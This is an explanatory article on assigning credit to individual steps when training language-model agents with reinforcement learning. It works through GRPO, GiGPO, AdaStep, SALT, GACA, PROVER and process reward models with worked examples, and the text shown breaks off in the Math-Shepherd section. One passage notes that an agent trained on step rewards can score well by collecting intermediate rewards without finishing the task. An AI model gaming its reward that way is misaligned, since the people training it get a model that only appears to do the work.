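# Credit assignment within agent trajectories using coarse step-level judgements

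## Training an agent with one reward per episode

Credit assignment is the problem of working out which actions in a long sequence caused the result at its end. It is an old problem in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) attributes the difficulty to the long delay between an action and its effect on the reward. Language-model agents face the same problem. They shop on a website, repair software or tidy a simulated house by writing a series of short texts, and training often supplies only one number at the end of the attempt, 1 for success or 0 for failure. Standard methods then credit or blame all of the agent's decisions equally. Some newer methods keep the final reward and add a rough judgement of each decision,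 sometimes just a yes or a no. How much these judgements can help depends on how the standard methods turn one number into updates for ten or fifty decisions.

A step is one decision of the agent, consisting of one model output and the observation that follows it. Many papers call this a "turn". A rollout (also called a trajectory or episode) is one complete attempt at a task. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. For a language model, it is the probability $\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$ of writing the text $a$ in the situation $s$, where $\theta$ is the model's weights. The outcome reward is the single number given at the end of a rollout.

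Rollouts can be long. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, gives a typical range of 5 to 20 steps for ALFWorld and WebShop, two simulated environments. The range is 10 to 30 steps for WebArena, where the agent browses the web, 20 to more than 100 for SWE-bench, where it repairs real software, and 50 to 100 for OSWorld, where it operates a desktop computer. In one SWE-bench set-up from the survey, agents averaged about 64 steps and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) per rollout.

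### ALFWorld and WebShop

Most experiments on step-level credit use the two smallest of these worlds. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household tasks from a visual robot simulator into a matching text game. The agent gets a goal, such as putting a pan on the dining table, and acts through commands like "go to", "open", "heat" and "clean". The 3,553 training tasks fall into six types. Each task begins with a search for an object, often in closed drawers and cabinets, so even a good rollout can contain several steps that find nothing.

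Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *WebShop*, built a mock online shop with 1.18 million real products and 12,087 written instructions. The agent types a search query or clicks a button: an item, an option such as size or colour, the next page, "Buy". Buying ends the episode and brings the only reward,

$$r = k\cdot\frac{m_a+m_o+p}{n_a+n_o+1}.$$

Here $n_a$ and $n_o$ are the numbers of attributes and options requested in the instruction, and $m_a$ and $m_o$ are how many of them the purchased product has. The term $p$ is 1 if the price is within the limit and 0 otherwise, and the factor $k$ lowers the reward for the wrong kind of product. For example, one instruction is to buy black-and-blue sneakers that are good in rain and soft-soled, for under 90 dollars. It has two attributes, one option (the colour) and a price limit, so a shoe that matches on everything but colour gets a reward of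 3/4. Papers report the average reward times 100 as the "score", and the share of episodes with a reward of exactly 1 as the success rate. Human experts succeeded on 59.6% of the instructions and needed 11.3 steps on average.

The maximum length of a rollout differs between papers. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) stops rollouts after 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, whereas *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) allows 30 in WebShop. Two WebShop success rates may therefore measure performance on somewhat different tasks.

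### The policy gradient and the advantage

Policy gradient methods repeat a simple loop. They sample rollouts with the current policy, estimate how the expected reward would change with each weight, and move the weights a little way uphill. In the general form that Schulman and colleagues use, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \Psi_t\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

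Moving the weights in the direction $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ makes the action $a_t$ more probable. The number $\Psi_t$ sets how far they move, and a negative $\Psi_t$ reverses the direction. In this setting, assigning credit means choosing $\Psi_t$.

The crudest choice is the total reward of the rollout. It is right on average but very noisy. With rewards of 0 and 1, failures contribute nothing at all. If a designer added 10 to every reward, training would push up every sampled action, good or bad, and only the small differences between the pushes would carry information. What the update needs is a number that is positive for better-than-usual actions and negative for worse-than-usual ones, which is the advantage:

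$$A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s).$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the expected reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. $V(s)$ is the expected reward when the policy also chooses the action in $s$. With an outcome reward of 0 or 1, $V(s)$ is the chance of success from $s$, and $A(s,a)$ is how much taking $a$ changes that chance.

Suppose a shopping agent is on a results page where the first item is right and the second is wrong, and it clicks each half the time. It goes on to succeed 30% of the time after the right click and 20% after the wrong one, since it can usually go back to the results. Then $V=0.25$, and the advantage is $+0.05$ for the right click and $-0.05$ for the wrong one.

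Subtracting $V$ introduces no error, because a baseline (a reference value subtracted from the reward) drops out of the expected gradient as long as it does not depend on the current action. For any function $b(s)$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[b(s)\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\big]=b(s)\sum_a \pi_\theta(a\mid s)\frac{\nabla_\theta\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta\sum_a\pi_\theta(a\mid s)=b(s)\,\nabla_\theta 1=0.$$

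The probabilities of all possible actions add up to one for any weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero. A well-chosen baseline therefore reduces noise without changing the average update. Schulman and colleagues prove this for baselines that depend on anything sampled before the current action. If the baseline $b$ depended on the action $a$ itself, it could not be factored out of the sum, and in general the expected gradient would change. A verdict on a step depends on the action, so the proof does not cover using it as a baseline.

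### A learned critic: PPO

$Q$ and $V$ are unknown, so the advantage has to be estimated. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) uses a second network, the critic, to predict $V$. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the critic as an additional copy of the model that predicts the remaining return at each token. PPO trains the critic to match the observed returns while it trains the policy with the advantages estimated using the critic.

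It also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. The objective multiplies each advantage by the ratio of the action's new probability to its old one. The gradient for an action is zero once this ratio rises above $1+\varepsilon$ if the advantage is positive, or falls below $1-\varepsilon$ if the advantage is negative.

To get from the critic's predictions to advantages, PPO usually relies on generalized advantage estimation. Its building block is the surprise at one step, with $\gamma$ a discount on later rewards:

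$$\delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}(\gamma\lambda)^l\,\delta_{t+l}.$$

With a single reward at the end and $\gamma=1$, every $\delta_t$ before the last step is the change in the predicted chance of success. The parameter $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later $\delta$ terms count towards the estimate for the present step. At $\lambda=0$ only the immediate change counts, which keeps noise low but leaves the estimate exposed to all of the critic's errors. At $\lambda=1$ the sum reduces to the final reward minus $V(s_t)$. This estimate is unbiased however poor the critic is, but it is noisy because it includes the randomness of all later steps.

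In the shopping example, suppose the agent clicks the wrong item, goes back, clicks the right one and buys it. Suppose also that the critic predicts the true chances of success.

| Step | Predicted chance before the step | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | $\lambda=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the wrong item | 0.25 | −0.05 | +0.075 | +0.75 |
| Go back | 0.20 | +0.05 | +0.25 | +0.80 |
| Click the right item | 0.25 | +0.05 | +0.40 | +0.75 |
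| Buy | 0.30 | +0.70 | +0.70 | +0.70 |

Only the first setting gives the wrong click a negative number, because the critic in this example is perfect, which real critics are not. Lambert notes that researchers have not settled on good practice for learning a value function from a language model, and the extra network also takes up memory.

### No critic: GRPO and the eight rollouts

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics problems, drops the critic. It samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the same task and lets the group's own average serve as the baseline:

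$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of rollout $i$ receives the same value $\hat A_i$, which we call the outcome advantage. In a mathematics problem, the value applies to every token of one answer, while for an agent it applies to every token of every step. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and usually adds a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

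Consider eight rollouts of one shopping task, of which two succeed. Eight is the group size that Feng, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training*, used, and it has stayed common for agents; *DeepSeekMath* could afford 64 answers per question. The mean reward is 0.25. The population standard deviation (dividing by eight, not seven) is $\sqrt{0.25\times0.75}\approx0.433$. So each step of a successful rollout gets

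$$\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx+1.73,$$

and each step of a failed one gets $-0.25/0.433\approx-0.58$. If the two successes took six and nine steps, all fifteen steps receive $+1.73$, including any that nearly ruined the purchase.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight per unit of reward to tasks that the agent almost always fails or almost always solves. With one success in eight attempts, the steps of the successful attempt get about $+2.65$ and the others $-0.38$; with four successes, the values are $+1$ and $-1$. Feng and colleagues suspect that this can unsettle training on hard agent tasks, and they also test a version without the division, in which one success in four attempts gives $+0.75$ and $-0.25$. Lambert points out that dropping the division shrinks the signal from a lone success on a very hard task, which may be the most valuable signal in the batch.

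The group mean includes the rollout's own reward, so the baseline isn't quite independent of the action. Averaging only the other seven rewards fixes this. Lambert shows that the resulting leave-one-out advantage equals the undivided GRPO advantage times $G/(G-1)$, here 8/7, so including the rollout's own reward changes the size of the update but not its direction.

When all eight rollouts fail, the mean and every numerator are 0. The standard deviation is also 0, so implementations add a small constant to it to avoid dividing by zero (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs*, 2026). Every step of every rollout then gets an outcome advantage of zero. The same happens when all eight succeed.

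This is the normal case for a weak agent. Feng and colleagues measured a 5.2% success rate on WebShop for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, before any training. If every task had that same chance of success, all eight rollouts would fail in about 65% of groups ($0.948^8$). The share would be higher if tasks varied in difficulty around the same average. Training on WebShop's graded score instead of success alone reduces the problem, because failed rollouts of unequal quality get different scores. ALFWorld's outcome reward depends only on whether the whole task succeeded, so all failed rollouts get the same reward.

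### The two errors of uniform credit

Giving all steps of a rollout the same number goes wrong in two ways.

A single reward per episode penalises useful steps in failed rollouts. If an agent writes a good search query and opens the right product but then buys the wrong size, the query and the mistake both receive $-0.58$. Zhang gives a long-horizon example in which an agent makes one wrong tool call at the third step, and each of the dozens of correct actions after it receives the same penalty as that call.

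Harmful steps in successful rollouts get rewarded. Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a WebShop rollout much like the one in the table above, in which the agent opens the second item, which is wrong, returns to the results, opens the first item and completes the task. In a group with two successes, GRPO gives the wrong click an advantage of $+1.73$, the same as the right click.

Both errors occur in single samples and cancel over enough rollouts, so uniform credit is eventually correct. With a baseline of 0.25 and no division by the standard deviation, the wrong click in the shopping example receives $+0.75$ in the 20% of cases where the agent recovers and $-0.25$ in the other 80%. The average is $0.15-0.20=-0.05$, which is the click's true advantage.

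Averaging over episodes reveals the sign of a wrong click's credit only slowly. The credit from a single episode has a standard deviation of 0.4, eight times the size of the click's average effect. After 64 wrong clicks on the same page, the standard error is 0.05, still as large as the effect, so the agent needs more samples before the sign is reliable. An agent seldom meets one situation that often while its policy stays fixed. A perfect step judgement would show the sign after one click, and even an unreliable one might save many rollouts.

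Zhang's survey notes that the number of steps alone doesn't determine how much noisier the training signal becomes in longer episodes, because the variance also depends on the baseline, on how the actions' gradients correlate and on which rollouts occur. Elsewhere, Zhang estimates that 100 steps with a binary reward make the signal-to-noise ratio per action roughly 100 times worse than in single-answer reasoning, but that figure is less safe to rely on. Zhang also reports that in RAGEN, a study of agent training, agents under sparse feedback settled into repetitive, safe behaviour.

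Agents can still learn from uniform credit. In the experiments of Feng and colleagues, GRPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from 4.1% to 72.8% in ALFWorld and from 5.2% to 56.8% in WebShop. PPO, whose learned critic could in principle distinguish between the steps of a rollout, reached only 54.4% and 51.5%. With the 7-billion-parameter model, PPO scored higher, at 80.4% and 68.7% against GRPO's 77.6% and 66.1%, but those gaps are about as large as the spread between the three training runs behind each figure. So a learned critic has not reliably improved on uniform credit, and any finer scheme has to beat a baseline that already works fairly well.

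### Sparse and dense reward

A reward is sparse if the agent receives it rarely, in the extreme case once per rollout, and dense if the agent receives one at every step or nearly every step. The distinction is about timing, so WebShop's final reward is sparse even though it can take many values between 0 and 1.

Sparse rewards are easy to compute and often hard to cheat. Once per rollout, a program checks the outcome the designer wants, such as the purchase or the position of the pan. The drawback is that training needs extra rollouts to make up for the noise and dead groups described above.

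Dense rewards provide a signal within each rollout, but they require many more judgements than one reward per episode. *Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* uses eight rollouts for each of 16 tasks per update and runs for 250 updates, which makes 32,000 outcomes to check. ALFWorld rollouts can last up to 50 steps, so scoring every step would take up to 1.6 million judgements.

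*DeepSeekMath* already includes a dense variant of GRPO. A process reward model, a network that scores intermediate steps, rates each line of reasoning. The method normalises these scores across the group and gives each token the sum of the normalised scores from its step onwards. On two mathematics benchmarks, this variant did better than GRPO with outcome rewards alone. Mathematics suits the method because a reader can often check whether one line follows from the last. Zhang argues that such checks are seldom possible for an agent's steps, because whether a search query was good depends on what the search returns, and whether a click was productive depends on where it leads.

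Even where steps can be checked, the labels are imperfect. *DeepSeekMath* reports that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K, a large collection of human verdicts on steps in mathematical solutions, are wrong, even though the annotators were trained. *TRIAGE* (2026), a method that sorts stretches of a rollout by the role they play, warns that free-form scores for agents can punish correct actions in failed rollouts, which step-level credit is meant to prevent, and can give too much credit to narration that merely sounds plausible. Adding step rewards to the total that the agent maximises can also change which behaviour is best, except under special forms of reward shaping (the practice of adding intermediate rewards). The agent may then do well by collecting intermediate rewards without completing the task.

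## Step credit from outcomes alone: GiGPO and its successors

Group-in-Group Policy Optimization (GiGPO), which Feng and colleagues tested against GRPO, assigns credit to steps by comparing the outcomes of rollouts that pass through the same state. For example, eight rollouts of one shopping task often reach the same results page, where some click the right item, some click the wrong one, and some move on to the next page. Comparing which rollouts eventually succeed gives a rough measure of each click without a judge. GiGPO is the baseline that methods with a judge have to beat.

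### Comparing actions taken in the same state

GiGPO computes the outcome advantage as GRPO does. It then looks for anchor states, which are environment states that occur more than once among the rollouts of a group. A hash table collects every visit to each state, and a rollout that returns to a page contributes one entry per visit. Each entry pairs the action with its discounted return,

$$R_t=\sum_{k=t}^{T}\gamma^{k-t}r_k .$$

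With a single reward of 1 at the final step $T$, this is just $\gamma^{T-t}$. Feng and colleagues set $\gamma=0.95$, so an action loses about 5% of its return for each further step the agent needs. The step credit compares the return with the average at the same state $\tilde s$, and GiGPO adds it to the outcome advantage $A^E$:

$$A^S_t=\frac{R_t-\operatorname{mean}(R\mid\tilde s)}{F},\qquad A_t=A^E+\omega A^S_t .$$

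$F$ is either the standard deviation of the returns at that state or 1. The mixing weight $\omega$ was 1 in all experiments, without tuning. The average return at the state estimates $V(s)$ and the single return estimates $Q(s,a)$, so $A^S$ estimates the true advantage, but it uses only one sample for $Q$.

Feng and colleagues compare the rollout described earlier (wrong item, back, right item, buy) with one in which the agent clicks "Next page" on the same results page and never finds the product. We assume that the first rollout is one of two successes among eight and $F$ is the standard deviation.

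| Action on the results page | Discounted return | Step credit | Outcome advantage | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click the right item | 0.95 | +0.81 | +1.73 | +2.54 |
| Click the wrong item | 0.857 | +0.60 | +1.73 | +2.33 |
| Next page | 0 | −1.41 | −0.58 | −1.99 |

The right click gets more credit than the wrong one, but only because of the discount. With $\gamma=1$, both would have a return of 1. Even with the discount, the wrong click gets nearly as much credit as the right one, because the failed rollout lowers the page's average return to far below that of either click.

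If the failed visit is replaced with one from a rollout that clicks the right item at once and buys it, the three returns are 0.857, 0.95 and 0.95, and the wrong click's step credit becomes −1.41. A two-step delay now gets as large a penalty as outright failure did in the table, because dividing by the standard deviation discards the size of the difference. With $F=1$, the penalty would be only −0.06.

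Even with this crude credit, GiGPO raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success rate from GRPO's 72.8% to 86.7% in ALFWorld and from 56.8% to 65.0% in WebShop. Setting $F=1$ gave 86.1% in ALFWorld and 67.4% in WebShop. The 7-billion-parameter model improved from 77.6% to 90.8% in ALFWorld and from 66.1% to 72.8% in WebShop (75.2% with $F=1$). Removing either term lowered success. Without the outcome advantage, success dropped substantially on every type of task, so the step comparison corrects the outcome signal but does not replace it. Grouping and arithmetic took 0.54 seconds of an iteration that lasted about 363 seconds.

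The sizes of the state groups change during training. In ALFWorld, fewer than 35% of the groups contained only one visit. Early on, more than a fifth contained ten or more, which Feng and colleagues attribute to invalid actions and repetitive loops. By iteration 140, most groups had six to eight members because the eight rollouts followed much the same path. If all eight take the same action in a state, their returns differ only because of what happened later, so there is less to learn from comparing them.

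### When the comparison fails

A state visited only once gets no step credit, because its average is its own return. If no state recurs, GiGPO reduces to GRPO. Search agents come close to this case, since each observation contains retrieved documents and a slightly different query can bring back different ones. Jung, Ramesh and colleagues (2026), in *Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen3.5 models with 2 billion and 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. GiGPO scored 36.2% against GRPO's 35.6% with the smaller model, and 41.8% against 40.9% with the larger one. Neither gap exceeds the spread between evaluation runs. GiGPO can also fail to help when states do recur, as in the same study's WebShop runs, where the larger model scored 40.9% with GiGPO and 45.7% with GRPO.

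States can also match when they shouldn't. An ALFWorld agent that arrives at a sink reads a list of what is there, which may be the same whether the pot in its hand is hot or cold. *Hierarchy-of-Groups Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (HGPO) therefore also groups steps by how much of their recent history agrees. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model and a history of two steps, HGPO scored 92.8% in ALFWorld against 90.2% for GiGPO. With four steps, the scores were 94.9% and 93.3%. GiGPO's own score rose from the original 86.7% to 93.3% through a newer code base and a longer history, a larger gain than HGPO added at either history length.

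When every rollout in a group fails, GiGPO's step credit vanishes along with the outcome advantage, apart from small penalties for invalid commands. (If all eight rollouts succeed, their discounted returns still differ, so GiGPO still gives more credit to the quicker routes.) ProGPO, another successor, addresses all-failure groups by comparing how much progress the rollouts made. A judge could also tell better steps from worse ones in such a group, and DM-PRM, one of the judged methods, adds its credit to GiGPO's.

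The third weakness is noise. *AdaStep* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from WebShop in which two rollouts on the same product page both choose the requested flavour, "three meat". One buys the product after 8 steps in total, while the other returns to the search results and takes 23. GiGPO gives the same correct click an advantage of +3.33 in the short rollout and −1.51 in the long one. In an ALFWorld task that calls for a cooled pot, four rollouts clean the pot at the sink, which does nothing to cool it. The one that later succeeds gets +4.13 for the cleaning, and the other three get −0.74.

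### AdaStep: trusting a comparison according to its noise

AdaStep keeps GiGPO's two terms but replaces the fixed $\omega$ with a separate weight for each state. Wang and colleagues choose the weight that brings the noisy step credit closest to the true advantage $A^*$ in mean squared error (here before any division by the standard deviation). Minimising $\mathbb{E}[(wA^S-A^*)^2\mid s]$ is a quadratic problem with the solution

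$$w^*(s)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[A^SA^*\mid s]}{\mathbb{E}[(A^S)^2\mid s]} .$$

The true advantage is unknown, but both expectations reduce to variances if the visits are independent samples. The numerator is $\frac{N-1}{N}\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]$ and the denominator $\frac{N-1}{N}\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s)$ for $N$ visits, so

$$w^*(s)=\frac{\operatorname{Var}_a[Q(s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s)}=1-\frac{\mathbb{E}_a[\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s,a)]}{\operatorname{Var}(R\mid s)} .$$

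The weight is the share of the variation in returns that the choice of action explains. Suppose two visits to the results page click the right item and both return 0.95, while two click the wrong item and return 0.857 and 0. The variance within each action averages 0.092 and the total variance is 0.160, so the weight is about 0.43. If one of the right clicks had also ended in failure, the weight would drop almost to zero. On the flavour click, AdaStep changes the two advantages from +3.33 and −1.51 to +1.07 and +0.35.

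The estimate needs at least two different actions in the state, each taken at least twice. The three-action example in the table above doesn't qualify. For groups like it, AdaStep falls back to a weight of 1, which is plain GiGPO, so the correction is missing where samples are scarcest. Noisy step credit was apparently still better than none, because when Wang and colleagues tried a fallback of 0 instead, success fell from 82.4% to 80.1% in WebShop and from 97.6% to 92.2% in ALFWorld.

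Groups that barely qualify get too high a weight. With two actions and two visits each, the estimated weight is one third on average even if the choice of action makes no difference, because the estimate includes chance differences between the two actions' averages.

Over three training runs with the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, AdaStep scored 97.7% in ALFWorld against 92.7% for GiGPO, and 82.4% against 77.6% in WebShop. Gains with other models were uneven. A 1.7-billion-parameter model improved by 0.7 points in WebShop and by 9.4 in ScienceWorld, a text world of simulated school experiments. Wang and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the credit on 3,666 groups of WebShop visits, computing it from half of the returns and using the other half as a reference. The squared error fell from 0.331 to 0.218. This is more direct evidence that the weights improve credit assignment than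 a success rate is, although the reference values are noisy.

### SALT: one credit for identical steps

Another way to stop the same click from getting opposite credits is to average them, as *SALT* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does. *SALT* merges a group's rollouts into a graph whose edges are steps and whose nodes are states, each covering the last three actions and observations. Two steps become one edge if they start from the same state, take the same action and lead to the same next state. All copies of a merged step receive the mean of their outcome advantages. Steps that occur in only one rollout keep their original advantage.

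In the group with two successes out of eight, a first search query that all eight rollouts share gets a credit of $(2\times1.73-6\times0.58)/8=0$. Since every rollout made the same query, it can't account for why some succeeded, and training no longer pushes it in either direction. If three rollouts click the same wrong item and one of them recovers, the click gets $(1.73-2\times0.58)/3\approx+0.19$ in all three. In the version published in 2026, Li and colleagues argue that this suits mistakes followed by recovery, since the corrective steps occur only in the successful rollout and keep their full +1.73.

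SALT's weakness is that it assumes steps unique to one successful rollout deserve their credit, so a pointless detour that only that rollout takes also keeps +1.73. Unlike GiGPO, SALT measures a merged step's average relative to the whole task rather than the state, so the best available action in a bad position can still get a negative number.

SALT's performance depends heavily on how strictly states have to match. When Li and colleagues compared only the latest action and observation, SALT merged too many steps and did worse than GRPO in ALFWorld. With a history of five steps, it merged so few that performance fell back towards GRPO's. Groups of four rollouts were too small for SALT to help. Exact matching was impractical in AppWorld, a set of simulated phone and web apps with free-form text, so Li and colleagues treated steps as equal if their embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning)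 had a cosine similarity above 0.8.

Adding SALT to GRPO produced moderate gains in ALFWorld, raising success from 81.8% to 85.2% with the 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 72.5% to 77.8% with the 7-billion-parameter model. Adding it to the leave-one-out method lowered the larger model's WebShop success from 76.8% to 75.2%, which is well within the spread between runs. PPO, which uses a learned critic, reached 85.5% in ALFWorld with the 7-billion-parameter model, outperforming GRPO with SALT.

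### GACA: a different mix for each decision

GiGPO gives the step comparison the same weight at every decision. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes GACA, which sets the weight by how surprising the agent's own output was. For each step it takes the average negative log-probability per token and divides it by the mean over the rollout's steps. The result $c_t$ is above 1 for outputs that were less predictable than usual. The advantage is then

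$$A_t=(1-\lambda_t)A^E_t+\lambda_tA^S_t,\qquad \lambda_t=\min\{0.5+0.25\,c_t,\;1\}.$$

An average step gets $\lambda_t=0.75$, while credit for a step twice as surprising as the average comes only from the local comparison. The idea is that an unpredictable output often means the agent had several plausible options, and the choice between them may affect the outcome. The log-probabilities are already available from training, so this adds only 0.09 seconds per iteration.

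Fixed weights in the same set-up, ALFWorld with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, show how much the mixture itself contributes:

| Weight on the step comparison | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 (outcome advantage only) | 85.94% |
| 0.25 | 91.20% |
| 0.5 | 93.05% |
| 0.75 | 92.41% |
| 1 (step comparison only) | 84.60% |
| GACA, varying by step | 96.88% |
| GACA, scores shuffled within each rollout | 88.54% |

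Mixing the two signals with any fixed weight from 0.25 to 0.75 captures most of the gain over using either alone. The shuffled control keeps the same weights in each rollout but assigns them to random steps. This lowers success by 8.34 points, to below every fixed mixture, so the benefit doesn't come only from varying the weights or from their average.

These figures are uncertain because the full method's result comes from one training run. That run was evaluated every five updates on the same set of tasks, and 96.88% is its best score. The ±0.64 reflects variation across three evaluations of one saved model. At update 150, the length of the original GiGPO runs, the score was 92.19%, the mean of three evaluations that ranged from 89.1% to 97.7%. Feng and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.7 to 4.7 points between separate GiGPO training runs in ALFWorld, so the full method's 3.83-point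 lead over the best fixed weight could be luck. The drop from shuffling is harder to attribute to chance, but it also needs to be replicated.

The evidence for the explanation of the gain is even weaker. A follow-up test resampled the agent's output 32 times at each of 64 states. Two samples led to different actions 17.9% of the time at the more surprising state of each pair, against 10.4% at the less surprising one, so the score does find states where the agent's choice of action varies more. The test also continued the rollouts to measure how much the choice of action changed the return. This variation was slightly lower at the more surprising states (0.171 against 0.250), but the interval was wide enough to allow a difference in either direction. The test therefore gives no clear evidence that the score finds states where the choice of action has more effect on the return.

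GACA also assigns credit to steps whose state was visited only once, by comparing each step's discounted return with those of all steps in the task's rollouts. This favours late steps regardless of their quality, because discounting makes returns grow towards the end of a successful rollout. Such single-visit steps made up under 4% of the trained agent's steps in ALFWorld, but they would be far more common in search.

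### PROVER: new rollouts from a chosen point

All the methods so far depend on which states the agent happens to revisit. The alternative is to return the agent to a chosen point and run it from there several times. VinePPO, a method for mathematical reasoning, does this at the boundaries between reasoning steps. Doing the same for an agent with fifty steps per rollout takes a lot of compute, so PROVER, by Jung and colleagues, uses a judge to choose which points to restart from and takes the credit itself from outcomes.

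PROVER works on groups with one, two or three successes out of eight. A language model (GPT-5.4-mini by default) reads the shortest successful rollout, searches the failed ones for a recurring difficulty, and picks a segment of at most four steps that overcame or avoided it. The training system then restores the environment just before and just after the segment, and runs $K=8$ fresh continuations from each point. The estimated effect is the difference in success rates,

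$$\hat\Delta=\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k^{\text{after}}-\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}R_k^{\text{before}} .$$

If $\hat\Delta$ is positive, PROVER adds it to the outcome advantage of every token the agent wrote in the segment. Otherwise the rollout keeps its ordinary GRPO credit. PROVER uses the continuations only for measurement and doesn't train on them.

For a fixed segment the estimate is unbiased, with variance

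$$\frac{p_{\text{after}}(1-p_{\text{after}})+p_{\text{before}}(1-p_{\text{before}})}{K},$$

where $p$ is the true chance of success at each point. Eight continuations are not many. In the earlier shopping example, the right click raises the chance of success from 0.25 to 0.30, and the standard deviation of $\hat\Delta$ would be 0.22. Bringing it down to 0.05, the size of the effect, would take about 160 continuations from each side. PROVER can therefore measure only large effects with any reliability, which makes the choice of segment important.

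Jung and colleagues point out that discarding negative estimates adds a bias. At a success rate of 0.25, a segment with no effect would still earn an average bonus of about 0.09. This bias is small next to the undivided outcome advantage of 0.75 for a success in a group with two successes, but it is always positive.

PROVER improved on GRPO in all six combinations of model and task. With the 2-billion-parameter model, success rose from 84.1% to 90.8% in ALFWorld, from 42.5% to 47.7% in WebShop and from 35.6% to 39.8% in the search task. The 4-billion-parameter model gained most in search, where GiGPO had little to compare, rising from 40.9% to 47.0%. GRPO with the same number of extra rollouts reached only 41.2%. The reported spreads reflect variation across evaluation runs, not across repeated training runs.

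A control experiment replaced the judge's segments with randomly chosen ones to test how much the judge contributes. With random segments, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 94.0% in ALFWorld, 42.4% in WebShop and 42.8% in search, compared with 98.3%, 47.9% and 47.0% with the default judge. In the search task, 62.5% of the judge's segments had a positive estimated effect, compared with 19.5% of the random ones.

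Many groups don't qualify for PROVER's sixteen extra continuations, and each continuation covers only the rest of an episode, which limits the added computation. With the 4-billion model, the agent generated 2.4% more tokens per update in ALFWorld, 11.6% more in WebShop and 16.8% more in search. Time per update grew more, from 1.39 to 2.25 minutes in search. Judge calls cost between 4 and 11 cents per update. Jung and colleagues used a method called SPO-chain to measure several fixed boundaries in every successful rollout of the same groups, which took 78% more tokens than GRPO in ALFWorld. PROVER also needs an environment that can return to an exact earlier state, which a simulator can do but a live website usually can't.

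Jung and colleagues also tested CriticSearch, which needs no restored states because the same language model assigns credit directly by giving yes-or-no verdicts on individual actions. They mixed these verdicts into the advantage with a weight of 0.25. With the smaller model, CriticSearch averaged 54.3% over the three tasks, almost the same as GRPO (54.1%) and below PROVER (59.4%). With the larger model, it averaged 62.3%, between GRPO (60.1%) and PROVER (64.4%).

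## Learned process reward models, from PRM800K to iStar

CriticSearch gets its yes-or-no verdicts from a general-purpose language model. Other methods train a process reward model instead, using human labels, the results of fresh continuations, or only the outcomes of whole rollouts. The scores work well for picking the best of many finished attempts, but they have a mixed record as training rewards.

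### Labels from people and from continuations

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) introduced PRM800K, the best-known set of step labels. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a model built on GPT-4 wrote for competition mathematics problems. In nearly all the data, people marked each step as positive, neutral or negative and stopped at the first negative one.

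The paper defines the labels in two ways. In the main text, a neutral step is an ambiguous one, such as a poor suggestion that is technically valid. In the labelling instructions, a neutral step is correct, reasonable and easy to check, and a positive step meets the same criteria and also moves the solution forward. Lightman and colleagues counted neutral steps as positive when scoring solutions because this gave the best results, though by less than a point.

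PRM800K's labellers mostly saw solutions that the current reward model rated highly but that ended in a wrong answer. Only 14% of the labelled solutions reached the right answer, yet the labellers accepted 73% of the steps they labelled. Giving every step in a solution the same credit, based on its final answer, would have penalised most of those acceptable steps.

The reward model predicts each step's label, and a solution's score is the product of the probabilities that its steps are right. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,860 solutions per problem solved 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 newer exam questions in mathematics and science, picking the best of 100 solutions gave 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote. Lightman and colleagues chose not to train the solution-writing model on these scores, so their results concern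 ranking finished solutions. A policy that learns to raise its score is a harder test of the reward model.

Human labels are expensive. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with continuations. A second model, the completer, starts from the end of a step and writes $N$ continuations $a_1,\dots,a_N$ to a final answer, which a program compares with the correct answer $a^*$. The soft label is the share that succeed, and the hard label is 1 if any of them does:

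$$y^{\text{soft}}=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}[a_j=a^*],\qquad y^{\text{hard}}=\mathbb{1}[\text{some } a_j=a^*].$$

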